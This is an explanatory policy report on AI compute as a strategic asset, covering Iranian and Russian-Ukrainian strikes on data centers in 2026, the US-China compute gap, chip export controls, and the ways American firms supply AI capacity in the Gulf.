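# AI Data Centers as Strategic Assets and as Targets Abroad

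## What AI infrastructure is and who competes over it

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment that artificial intelligence runs on: AI chips, the data centers that house them, and the power, cooling and cables that both need. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's A100, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. The capacity to train and run AI models on this equipment is called compute. States compete for compute, and the United States places some of its companies' capacity in other countries, especially in the Gulf. In 2026, data centers became targets in two wars. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers in September and October.

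### From a phone to a chip

Suppose someone in Dubai types a question into a chatbot on a phone. The phone breaks the text into packets and sends them by radio to a cell tower or home router. From there they travel as light through optical fiber. If the chatbot runs in a data center on another continent, part of the route almost certainly lies on the seabed, because undersea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents. At the data center, an ordinary server checks the user's account, fetches the earlier conversation from storage and passes everything to a group of AI chips that hold the model in memory.

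The model is a large file of numbers called parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model has to be split across at least two chips, which constantly exchange partial results. The chips process the whole question at once and then produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the parameters. The answer then goes back to the phone over the same kind of route.

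An AI data center needs power, cooling, a network connection, working chips and intact stored data. Power is the largest of these needs. A rack, or cabinet of servers, uses around 60 kilowatts in an AI data center and around 10 in a general-purpose one. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling has to run continuously. If it stops, the servers soon shut themselves down. Batteries and diesel generators can supply power during an outage for as long as the fuel lasts.

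Network connections matter as much to a data center as its power supply. Verineia Codrean of the consultancy EUROATLAS told CNN that without reliable connections, even a fully powered data center can become an isolated collection of hardware, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian summary of CNN's analysis. Jonathan Hjembo of the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography was less worried about the internet as a whole, which he said has weak spots but no single point of failure.

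Some of these parts are much easier to replace than others. Utility crews can often restore power within days, and network engineers can send traffic around a broken cable. Replacement chips have to come from a supplier, who may be unable or unwilling to sell them. An operator cannot replace a customer's records if the only copy is lost.

### Training and running a model

Companies use AI chips to train models and to run them. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of text in batches, adjusting the model's parameters slightly after each batch so that it predicts the text better. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer requests like the one from Dubai.

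A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and running it takes about two. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. A 1,000-token reply takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so training takes as much arithmetic as about four billion replies. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic working rate for an A100, one chip would need nearly 190 years to train the model, and a thousand chips would need about ten weeks.

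Chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so developers want them close together on a fast internal network, which favors very large sites. A fault in a few chips can stall the rest, so engineers save the model's parameters to storage at regular intervals. If a saved copy survives elsewhere, a developer whose site is destroyed loses chips and time but keeps the saved work.

Running a model is easier to spread across sites than training one, because each request is separate and any site with a copy of the parameters and some spare chips can answer it. But users notice at once when a model stops responding, while few people outside a company would know that a training run had paused for a week.

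### Cloud regions and AI campuses

The term "data center" covers both facilities for everyday cloud services and facilities built specifically for AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Some sites serve both purposes, including two owned by the Russian internet company Yandex.

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a company uses to rent out general computing services. Its customers might include a bank that keeps its payment records there, a delivery app or a government ministry. The Amazon sites that Iran hit belonged to cloud regions, and they were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

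An AI campus is a very large site used mainly to train or run AI models. Its owners state its size in megawatts or gigawatts of power. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has planned a 5-gigawatt campus, with about a hundred times the capacity of a 49.5-megawatt data center under construction in Vernon, California, pictured in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). The original plan gave the campus ten square miles of land, while the historical average for a data center is about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

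The difference between a cloud region and an AI campus affects what an attacker can achieve. Damage to a cloud region first affects the businesses and agencies that rent space in it, most of which are probably nearby, whereas an AI campus may serve a handful of model developers whose users are all over the world. The Gulf strikes so far are evidence about cloud regions, and weaker evidence about how a multi-gigawatt campus would fare.

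Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides every region into availability zones. AWS says each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own backup power and network links, in separate buildings from other zones. It says the zones in a region are many kilometers apart, but all within 100 kilometers of each other.

The need to copy data between zones limits how far apart they can be. A bank, for example, may want its database to confirm a payment only after a second zone has also stored it. Light travels through about 200 kilometers of fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip between zones 100 kilometers apart adds about one millisecond to each payment. A second copy 5,000 kilometers away would add about 50 milliseconds. With copies in two nearby zones, a customer can set up its software to switch from one to the other without interruption, as AWS's *Resilience in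 Amazon Virtual Private Cloud* describes.

AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the events that should never affect two zones at once: loss of utility power, water supply or fiber links, as well as earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The design depends on zones failing independently. If they do, and each is down one hour in a thousand, two particular zones will be down together only one hour in a million.

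The list omits armed attack, which breaks the assumption that zones fail independently, because one government can strike several zones on the same day. A distance of 100 kilometers, though ample against a flood, gives very little protection against a state with long-range drones. Lherault, an expert, told the trade publication TechChannel that losing several zones is very unlikely but that a regional disaster, natural or man-made, could cause it.

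The remedy is a copy in another region, which customers must arrange themselves because AWS does not copy data between regions automatically. But Gulf governments require companies to keep sensitive data inside national borders, according to Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of an article in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. If a provider has only one region in such a country, a customer bound by the rule cannot lawfully keep a copy of that data in another region unless the government makes an exception.

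### The states and companies involved

The leading cloud companies are American. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all operate clusters of data centers in the Middle East. The U.S. government also strongly influences who can buy advanced chips, which makes it hard for Gulf governments to reduce their dependence on American technology.

Local opposition to data centers in the United States gives American companies a reason to look abroad. It had blocked projects worth about $130 billion by July 2026, and Silicon Valley companies are exploring whether to move some of their computing offshore, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute.

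China is America's main rival in AI. It is also a major customer for Gulf energy and has become more active in the region's diplomacy, as *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reports. *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (文, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributes to Newsweek the view that competition with China is part of the American case for building data centers in the Gulf, where they add capacity without provoking voters at home.

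A Kremlin-aligned university, which has little reason to exaggerate the gap, estimates that Russia trails both countries by as much as three to five years. Russia cannot freely buy cutting-edge chips, and many of its engineers left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yandex's three supercomputers run on A100 chips that Russia could not easily replace. In October 2026, Ukraine sent drones against Yandex's data centers in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

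Iran can strike the Gulf's data centers with drones and missiles and threatens to do so again. It faces a severe currency crisis and record inflation, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to sell computing to the world as a business beyond oil and gas. Together they hold most of the roughly 115 data centers in the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council, according to a count by the market research firm Arizton, cited by Știrile ProTV. The Emirati company G42 is the local partner in the 5-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia has the most new capacity on the way, about 3.8 gigawatts. In 2024 its sovereign wealth fund announced an AI hub with Google Cloud in the east of the country. Bahrain hosts one of the cloud sites that Iranian drones damaged.

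### The position in early December 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28 has not ended. A ceasefire began on April 8, but the two sides still exchange fire around the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. Iran is trying to close the strait to ships that do not coordinate with its forces, while the US Navy escorts tankers through it and blockades Iranian ports. Qatar was still trying to revive negotiations on December 1, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026).

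Accounts differ on how severe the fighting is. The New York Times reported that Iran has struck at least 15 merchant ships since mid-November and that the exchanges are the most intense since the summer (relayed in The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz said to reach highest intensity since summer*). ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) counted more reported attacks in the strait in October and November than in any earlier month of the war. *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) noted that the Pentagon maintains the situation is under control, though American forces may have suffered more damage than it has disclosed.

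A return to full-scale war is possible, but neither government seems eager for one. President Trump said in November that he was highly unlikely to need to order it, and the Times reported that Iranian officials do not want it either. In Iran's latest threat against the data centers, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran could attack US-linked sites in the region if Washington orders new strikes. The UAE is revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). On December 5, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, offered to return to diplomacy if Washington accepts seven Iranian demands, according to *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands* (The Jerusalem Post).

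| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The United States and the UAE announce an AI campus that G42 will build with American companies. |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran, which fires missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states. |
| Early March 2026 | Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain. |
| April 8, 2026 | A ceasefire begins. |
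| June 2026 | The United States and Iran agree on a memorandum of understanding, which soon breaks down. |
| September 11, 2026 | Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plan for the campus. |
| September–October 2026 | Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers. |
| November 30, 2026 | News outlets report Rezaei's threat against US-linked data centers. |
| December 2, 2026 | The New York Times describes the fighting around Hormuz as the most intense since the summer. |
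| December 5, 2026 | Araghchi says that Iran is ready for either diplomacy or a new war. |

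## What makes compute a strategic asset

A strategic asset is something whose possession or loss changes what a state can do to its rivals or withstand from them. A high price does not make something strategic. A luxury hotel in Dubai can cost more than a data center, but losing the hotel would not force any government to change its war plans.

Critical infrastructure usually means systems whose failure would do serious harm at home. American law applies the term to systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A city's waterworks is critical infrastructure but not usually a strategic asset, because the country cannot use it to put pressure on anyone abroad and losing it would rarely change the course of a conflict. Some things are both, such as a port through which a country imports its food and supplies its navy.

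Governments already treat compute as strategic. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025, according to Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Whether the two governments are right depends on four claims:

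1. What an AI system can do depends on the compute behind it.
2. Compute is scarce, and a few countries and companies hold most of it.
3. A state that controls compute can deny it to others.
4. AI capability converts into economic and military power.

The argument depends on all four. For instance, if a rival could build equally good models with far less hardware, withholding chips from it would achieve little.

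### Compute and capability

The belief that capability depends on compute goes back to experiments with language models of different sizes. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts how researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, and later at OpenAI, found that a model's errors shrink predictably as developers add parameters, training text and compute. The usual measure of error is loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. These gains were expensive, but a company could estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it.

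Jared Kaplan led those experiments and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 10²⁶ operations would train the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section about 170 times.

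*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. A country that cannot buy enough chips for today's best model might therefore be able to match it later with fewer chips, just by waiting for algorithms to improve.

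Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for success. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss after the first stage, called pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning also takes compute. Pretraining once accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, but newer methods use significant amounts that regulators often fail to count, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI. The Sonnet scores are therefore a good reason to stop judging models by pretraining compute alone, but a weaker reason to think that compute no longer matters.

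Finding better methods also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labor includes work by AI systems, and compute means the chips available for research. With the same labor and a sixteenth of the compute, a lab would progress about 29% as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so the 29% is only an illustration.

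AI systems now do part of this research, and analysts disagree about how much they contribute. Tadepalli reports that the evaluator METR credited AI with 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic. His estimate, which accounts for growth in research compute, is under half. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on.

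Some methods help mainly in large training runs, so they favor whoever has the most chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient.

Efficiency gains make a given level of capability cheaper to reach, but they help a lab much less in getting there first. If every chip does six times as much useful work as a year ago, a company with sixteen times as many chips as its rival still has a sixteenfold lead. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

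### Who holds the compute

Analysts measure different AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

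The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate of national shares. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) adds up the power capacity of data centers of every kind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a comparison of the leading AI labs, and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares two large sites.

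| Measure | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute, 2025 (Tao) | About 70% | About 15% | About 5 times |
| Power capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | About 2.3 times |
| Compute available to the leading labs (ChinaTalk) | Not given | Not given | About 16 times |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, in H100-equivalents (Cottier and Bye) | Roughly 1.2 million | 81,000 | About 14 times |

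The rest of the world has the remaining 15% or so of AI compute. China's data centers have more than 40% as much power as America's but far less AI compute, which suggests that China is short of advanced chips rather than buildings or electricity.

China's total compute is uncertain. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put it at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In October the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. IFP's count includes smuggled chips and about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese customers rent from clouds abroad. It expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the 2027 total.

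Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images to study Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that, how much electricity the servers could use. They then compared this estimate with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes. The three buildings in operation hold an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.

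Together these chips have about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger should grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, but Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then. More electricity alone would not close the gap, because Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. A Chinese site with the same power supply would get about 40% as much compute.

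The shortage begins in chip manufacturing. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and it does not ship them to China, so China's main chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older equipment. According to Center for a New American Security figures cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an estimated 26% of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. At those rates, SMIC would have to make about three and a half times as many chips of the same size to get the same number of working ones.

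AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. By then, Nvidia should also get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would let it produce about 100 times as much compute as Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

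Chinese state media dispute this. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* cites a computing center in Wuxi where 2,000 chips from the Chinese company Moore Threads run at nearly full capacity. That is good evidence that Chinese chips work, but 2,000 is less than 2% of the number in Horinger.

Electricity is a more serious problem for the American position. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. New transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years, and the United States imports many of its transformers, some of them from China. Heffernan expects energy to decide the contest. If American companies have chips they cannot power, the country's lead in chips will overstate its lead in working compute. Waiting for power also gives these companies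 a reason to build where it is available sooner, such as the Gulf.

### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can turn an economic network against its other members. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

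Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The United States has used SWIFT for its own purposes without owning it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The chip industry has similar hubs. American law applies to many foreign factories because they depend on American technology, so the US government can restrict chips that never pass through the United States. The October 2022 controls set limits on a chip's processing power and on the speed of its links to other chips, according to Gupta and Reddie. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really meant to slow China's progress in AI. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors, and training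 a leading model could take millions by 2030, according to the same paper.

There is good evidence that the controls limit China's supply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to the controls.

A cloud company can close a customer's account the same day, but a chip keeps working for years after its sale, whatever Washington decides later. The cloud company also knows which accounts are using its chips, though it may not know who is behind them. The US government knows less about this use than it could, and ChinaTalk argues that it cannot tell how China uses compute unless it requires providers to verify their customers' identities.

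Denial also depends on a government's willingness to maintain it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that assigned most countries a quota of advanced chips. The Trump administration announced within four months that it would withdraw the framework, and in December 2025 it authorized sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Gupta and Reddie blame the reversals on Washington's failure to define the harm it wanted to prevent, which left the rules open to commercial bargaining.

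The strongest evidence against denying China compute is how close it remains to the United States in AI. IFP calculated that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should put American labs about 13 months ahead. A rough check gives a similar figure. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a lab's own compute grows at that rate while its methods improve sixfold a year, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and it makes up a sixteenfold gap in just over 12 months.

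Chinese models have actually trailed by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the observed gap because American labs often delay releasing their best models. Even so, a state can withhold chips more easily than it can stop others from learning by using its models.

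How many months a rival's best model lags behind is only one measure of the effect of denying that rival compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep an important advantage in total compute. Countries with equally good models can still differ greatly in how many people and companies they can serve.

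### From AI capability to national power

If two countries have the same AI model but one has five times as many chips to run it on, that country can run about five times as many copies at once to write software, test drug candidates or look for flaws in an enemy's computer systems. The strategic value is easiest to show for software, because a model that can write and test programs can also write programs that break into computers.

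*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models this kind of competition. Each country tries to expand its own supply of AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and to degrade its adversary's. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's drone strikes on data centers as a direct way to degrade an adversary's supply. The model shows how a race could develop, but it does not measure how much power AI brings. Clancy and Naugle assume that national power in AI depends on a country's total compute.

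Gupta and Reddie object that much military AI needs very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models on Nvidia processors roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Developers in China compiled a dataset for training software to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Export controls on the most powerful chips would not stop either project.

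These examples undermine the idea that denying a rival advanced chips keeps its armed forces from using AI. They are weaker evidence against the idea that large amounts of compute bring other advantages, such as faster research or more extensive searches for software flaws. But most evidence for those advantages is still about what AI can do, and few studies trace the effect to a stronger economy or a military success. This makes the fourth claim the least certain.

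### Three cases

A gigawatt AI campus with current Nvidia chips would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. (Horinger has about 480 per megawatt, and Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient.) That is 8% of the world total in January 2026, though a smaller share of today's. Losing the campus could delay a leading company's next model or force the company to ration service, and replacing the chips and buildings would take a long time. This makes such campuses strategic assets for the United States, whose companies own or use them.

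Compute's value to a host country is harder to judge. Clancy and Naugle suggest measuring AI sovereignty by the fraction of a nation's compute that comes from its own resources. They compare reliance on foreign capacity to an air force's reliance on another country's airfield, which it could lose access to. A host whose data centers run on foreign chips under foreign export licenses is in a similar position, even though the buildings are on its own land.

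An ordinary cloud region in Bahrain is critical infrastructure for the banks and government offices that rely on it. But it contributes little to American AI, and much of its work can move elsewhere. AWS reported in September that most customers of the damaged Gulf sites had been able to resume operations in other regions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Losing the region would barely change the contest between the United States and China. Bahrain has more at stake, since a long outage could weaken its ability to withstand pressure from Iran. Military use of the same servers would make them more important to an enemy.

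The third case is an old supercomputer whose owner cannot buy new chips, as with Yandex's machines in Russia. It may be slow and worth little by world standards. But an American company that lost the same machine could order a faster one, while the Russian owner might have to do without. The supercomputer is therefore a strategic asset for Russia if the state relies on it for work that no other machine in the country can take over.

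### Oil and enriched uranium

Compute resembles oil in that many industries need it, a few suppliers dominate, and those suppliers can refuse to sell. In 1973 Arab producers cut output and embargoed the United States and several other countries that supported Israel. But oil trades on a world market, so the embargoed countries could buy from other producers, and importers everywhere paid higher prices. A chip export license names a particular buyer, so a government can apply pressure much more precisely, unless its targets get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting compute.

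An economy burns its oil, so a complete cutoff would hurt as soon as reserves ran low. A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has, but it falls behind as others add more. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year and one country's does not grow, that country's share drops by 60%. Governments can also store oil for an emergency, but they can't store computing time, because an hour that a chip spends idle is lost.

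Chips are much less interchangeable than grades of crude oil, many of which refineries can blend and process. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China makes 60% or more of the world's mainstream chips and could simply link more of them together. ChinaTalk replied that such figures include the chips in washing machines and car engines, which cannot train an AI model. Washington and American companies also have some choice about which countries get their data centers, whereas oil companies have to drill where the oil is.

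People who want governments to control AI more tightly often compare compute to enriched uranium. Uranium enrichment and advanced AI both need large, expensive facilities and key equipment made by only a few suppliers, and both have civilian and military uses. AI sites may be easier to find than enrichment plants. Iran and North Korea built enrichment plants in secret, while Epoch AI could estimate Horinger's compute from the cooling equipment visible from space.

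However, no amount of compute marks the point at which a model becomes a weapon. For uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Most compute also serves civilian purposes. Unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied to another continent in hours.

The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas a simple bomb still uses about as much uranium as it did in 1945. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish now warns that it would miss some very capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If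 efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress.

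## What it means to project AI capacity abroad

A state projects AI capacity abroad when it extends its influence by placing or controlling compute on another state's territory. The sponsor state is the one whose companies, chips or export permissions support a facility, and the host state is the one where the facility is located. Much American AI equipment abroad does not fit this definition. A chip in a Saudi data center, for example, may be an ordinary export, like an airliner, if the seller has no control over it after delivery.

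### Five ways to supply compute

American companies supply AI capacity to other countries in five main ways. These differ in who owns the hardware, who can switch it off and who bears the loss if an attack destroys it.

| Arrangement | Gulf example | Owner of the hardware | Who can switch it off | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Nvidia and Humain | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
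| Operating a US cloud region | Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | The US company | The US company, or the host by cutting the power | The US company, and customers without a second copy of their data |
| Building a campus with a US tenant | Stargate UAE | The local builder, though the tenant may own chips | The tenant (software) or the builder (power) | Mainly the builder, but the tenant loses its compute |
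| Licensing a foreign-owned operator | G42's own cloud | The operator | The operator; Washington can only stop new chips | The operator |
| Remote access to models hosted at home | A Gulf company using an American model | The US company | The US company | Nobody, since no hardware is abroad |

The most straightforward chip sale is Nvidia's May 2025 agreement to deliver 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) compared four Gulf deals and found that this one gave the host country the most autonomy, because Humain will run the chips itself.

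Amazon runs its own servers in a cloud region, but the host country can still cut the electricity, as authorities did after the Iranian strikes started fires, according to Hindustan Times. Amazon has to replace the equipment, and it has given affected customers relief on their bills. Some customers also lost data. AWS said in September that it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain before the region went offline, according to EnterpriseAM, a business publication.

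An American tenant on a campus runs the software, while the landlord controls the building and its power. In a Gulf deal, the local partner usually owns the buildings but not necessarily the chips, so an attack could cost both sides money. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, points out that Gulf states often put up the capital for these projects, which greatly reduces the American companies' financial risk. But even a tenant whose landlord paid for everything would lose the compute in an attack and have to replace it while chips are scarce.

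Like any buyer, a licensed foreign operator owns its chips, but it accepts continuing American conditions on security and reporting. This category overlaps with chip sales, since Humain also needed a license. Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42 also mixes categories. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and runs its own cloud inside G42's data centers. Under a binding agreement between the companies, G42 screens out Chinese customers, and Microsoft can take disputes to arbitration in London.

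Remote access to AI models requires no American hardware in the customer's country. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 in November 2026 to use AI models for planning oil production and sales. If OpenAI serves those models from data centers in the United States, it can suspend the service immediately, and an attack on the UAE would not destroy the chips that run them.

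An outright chip sale is trade. Remote access is also trade because the compute stays in the United States, even though it gives the sponsor the firmest control of the five arrangements. A campus with an American tenant counts as projection if the sponsor's government negotiated the terms and can enforce them, and so does a licensed operator. If nobody enforces the license's conditions, it only permits a sale.

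A cloud region falls somewhere between ordinary trade and a campus built under an agreement between governments. Amazon rents out computing in the Gulf as a business, but American investigators with a warrant can obtain data that an American company stores anywhere in the world. Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf regions, so a commercial purpose evidently does not guarantee safety.

### American export policy

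The UAE's ties to China limited its access to American chips under President Biden, though his administration approved some in September 2024 for a facility that Microsoft runs there. The Trump administration was more generous. On May 15, 2025, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership" and the 5-gigawatt campus.

According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate its data centers. Only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers would have access to the compute. Under the terms in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE would also build, finance or invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as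 those in the UAE.

Neither document specified the number of chips. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites Reuters' sources as saying the UAE might be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Chavez reports that 100,000 a year were expected to go to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating in the country.

The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the sale as a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy."

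Meanwhile, the administration was setting up a program to sell American AI to other countries as well. An executive order, number 14320, told the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages, meaning everything from chips to finished applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply. Each group had to cover five layers:

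1. chips, servers and other hardware, including cloud services
2. data pipelines and labeling
3. AI models
4. security
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or finance

Commerce presumes that the package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. Groups may not include companies from "countries of concern," such as China. A foreign company can supply the largest share of the hardware, or the models, only in exceptional cases and only in its own country.

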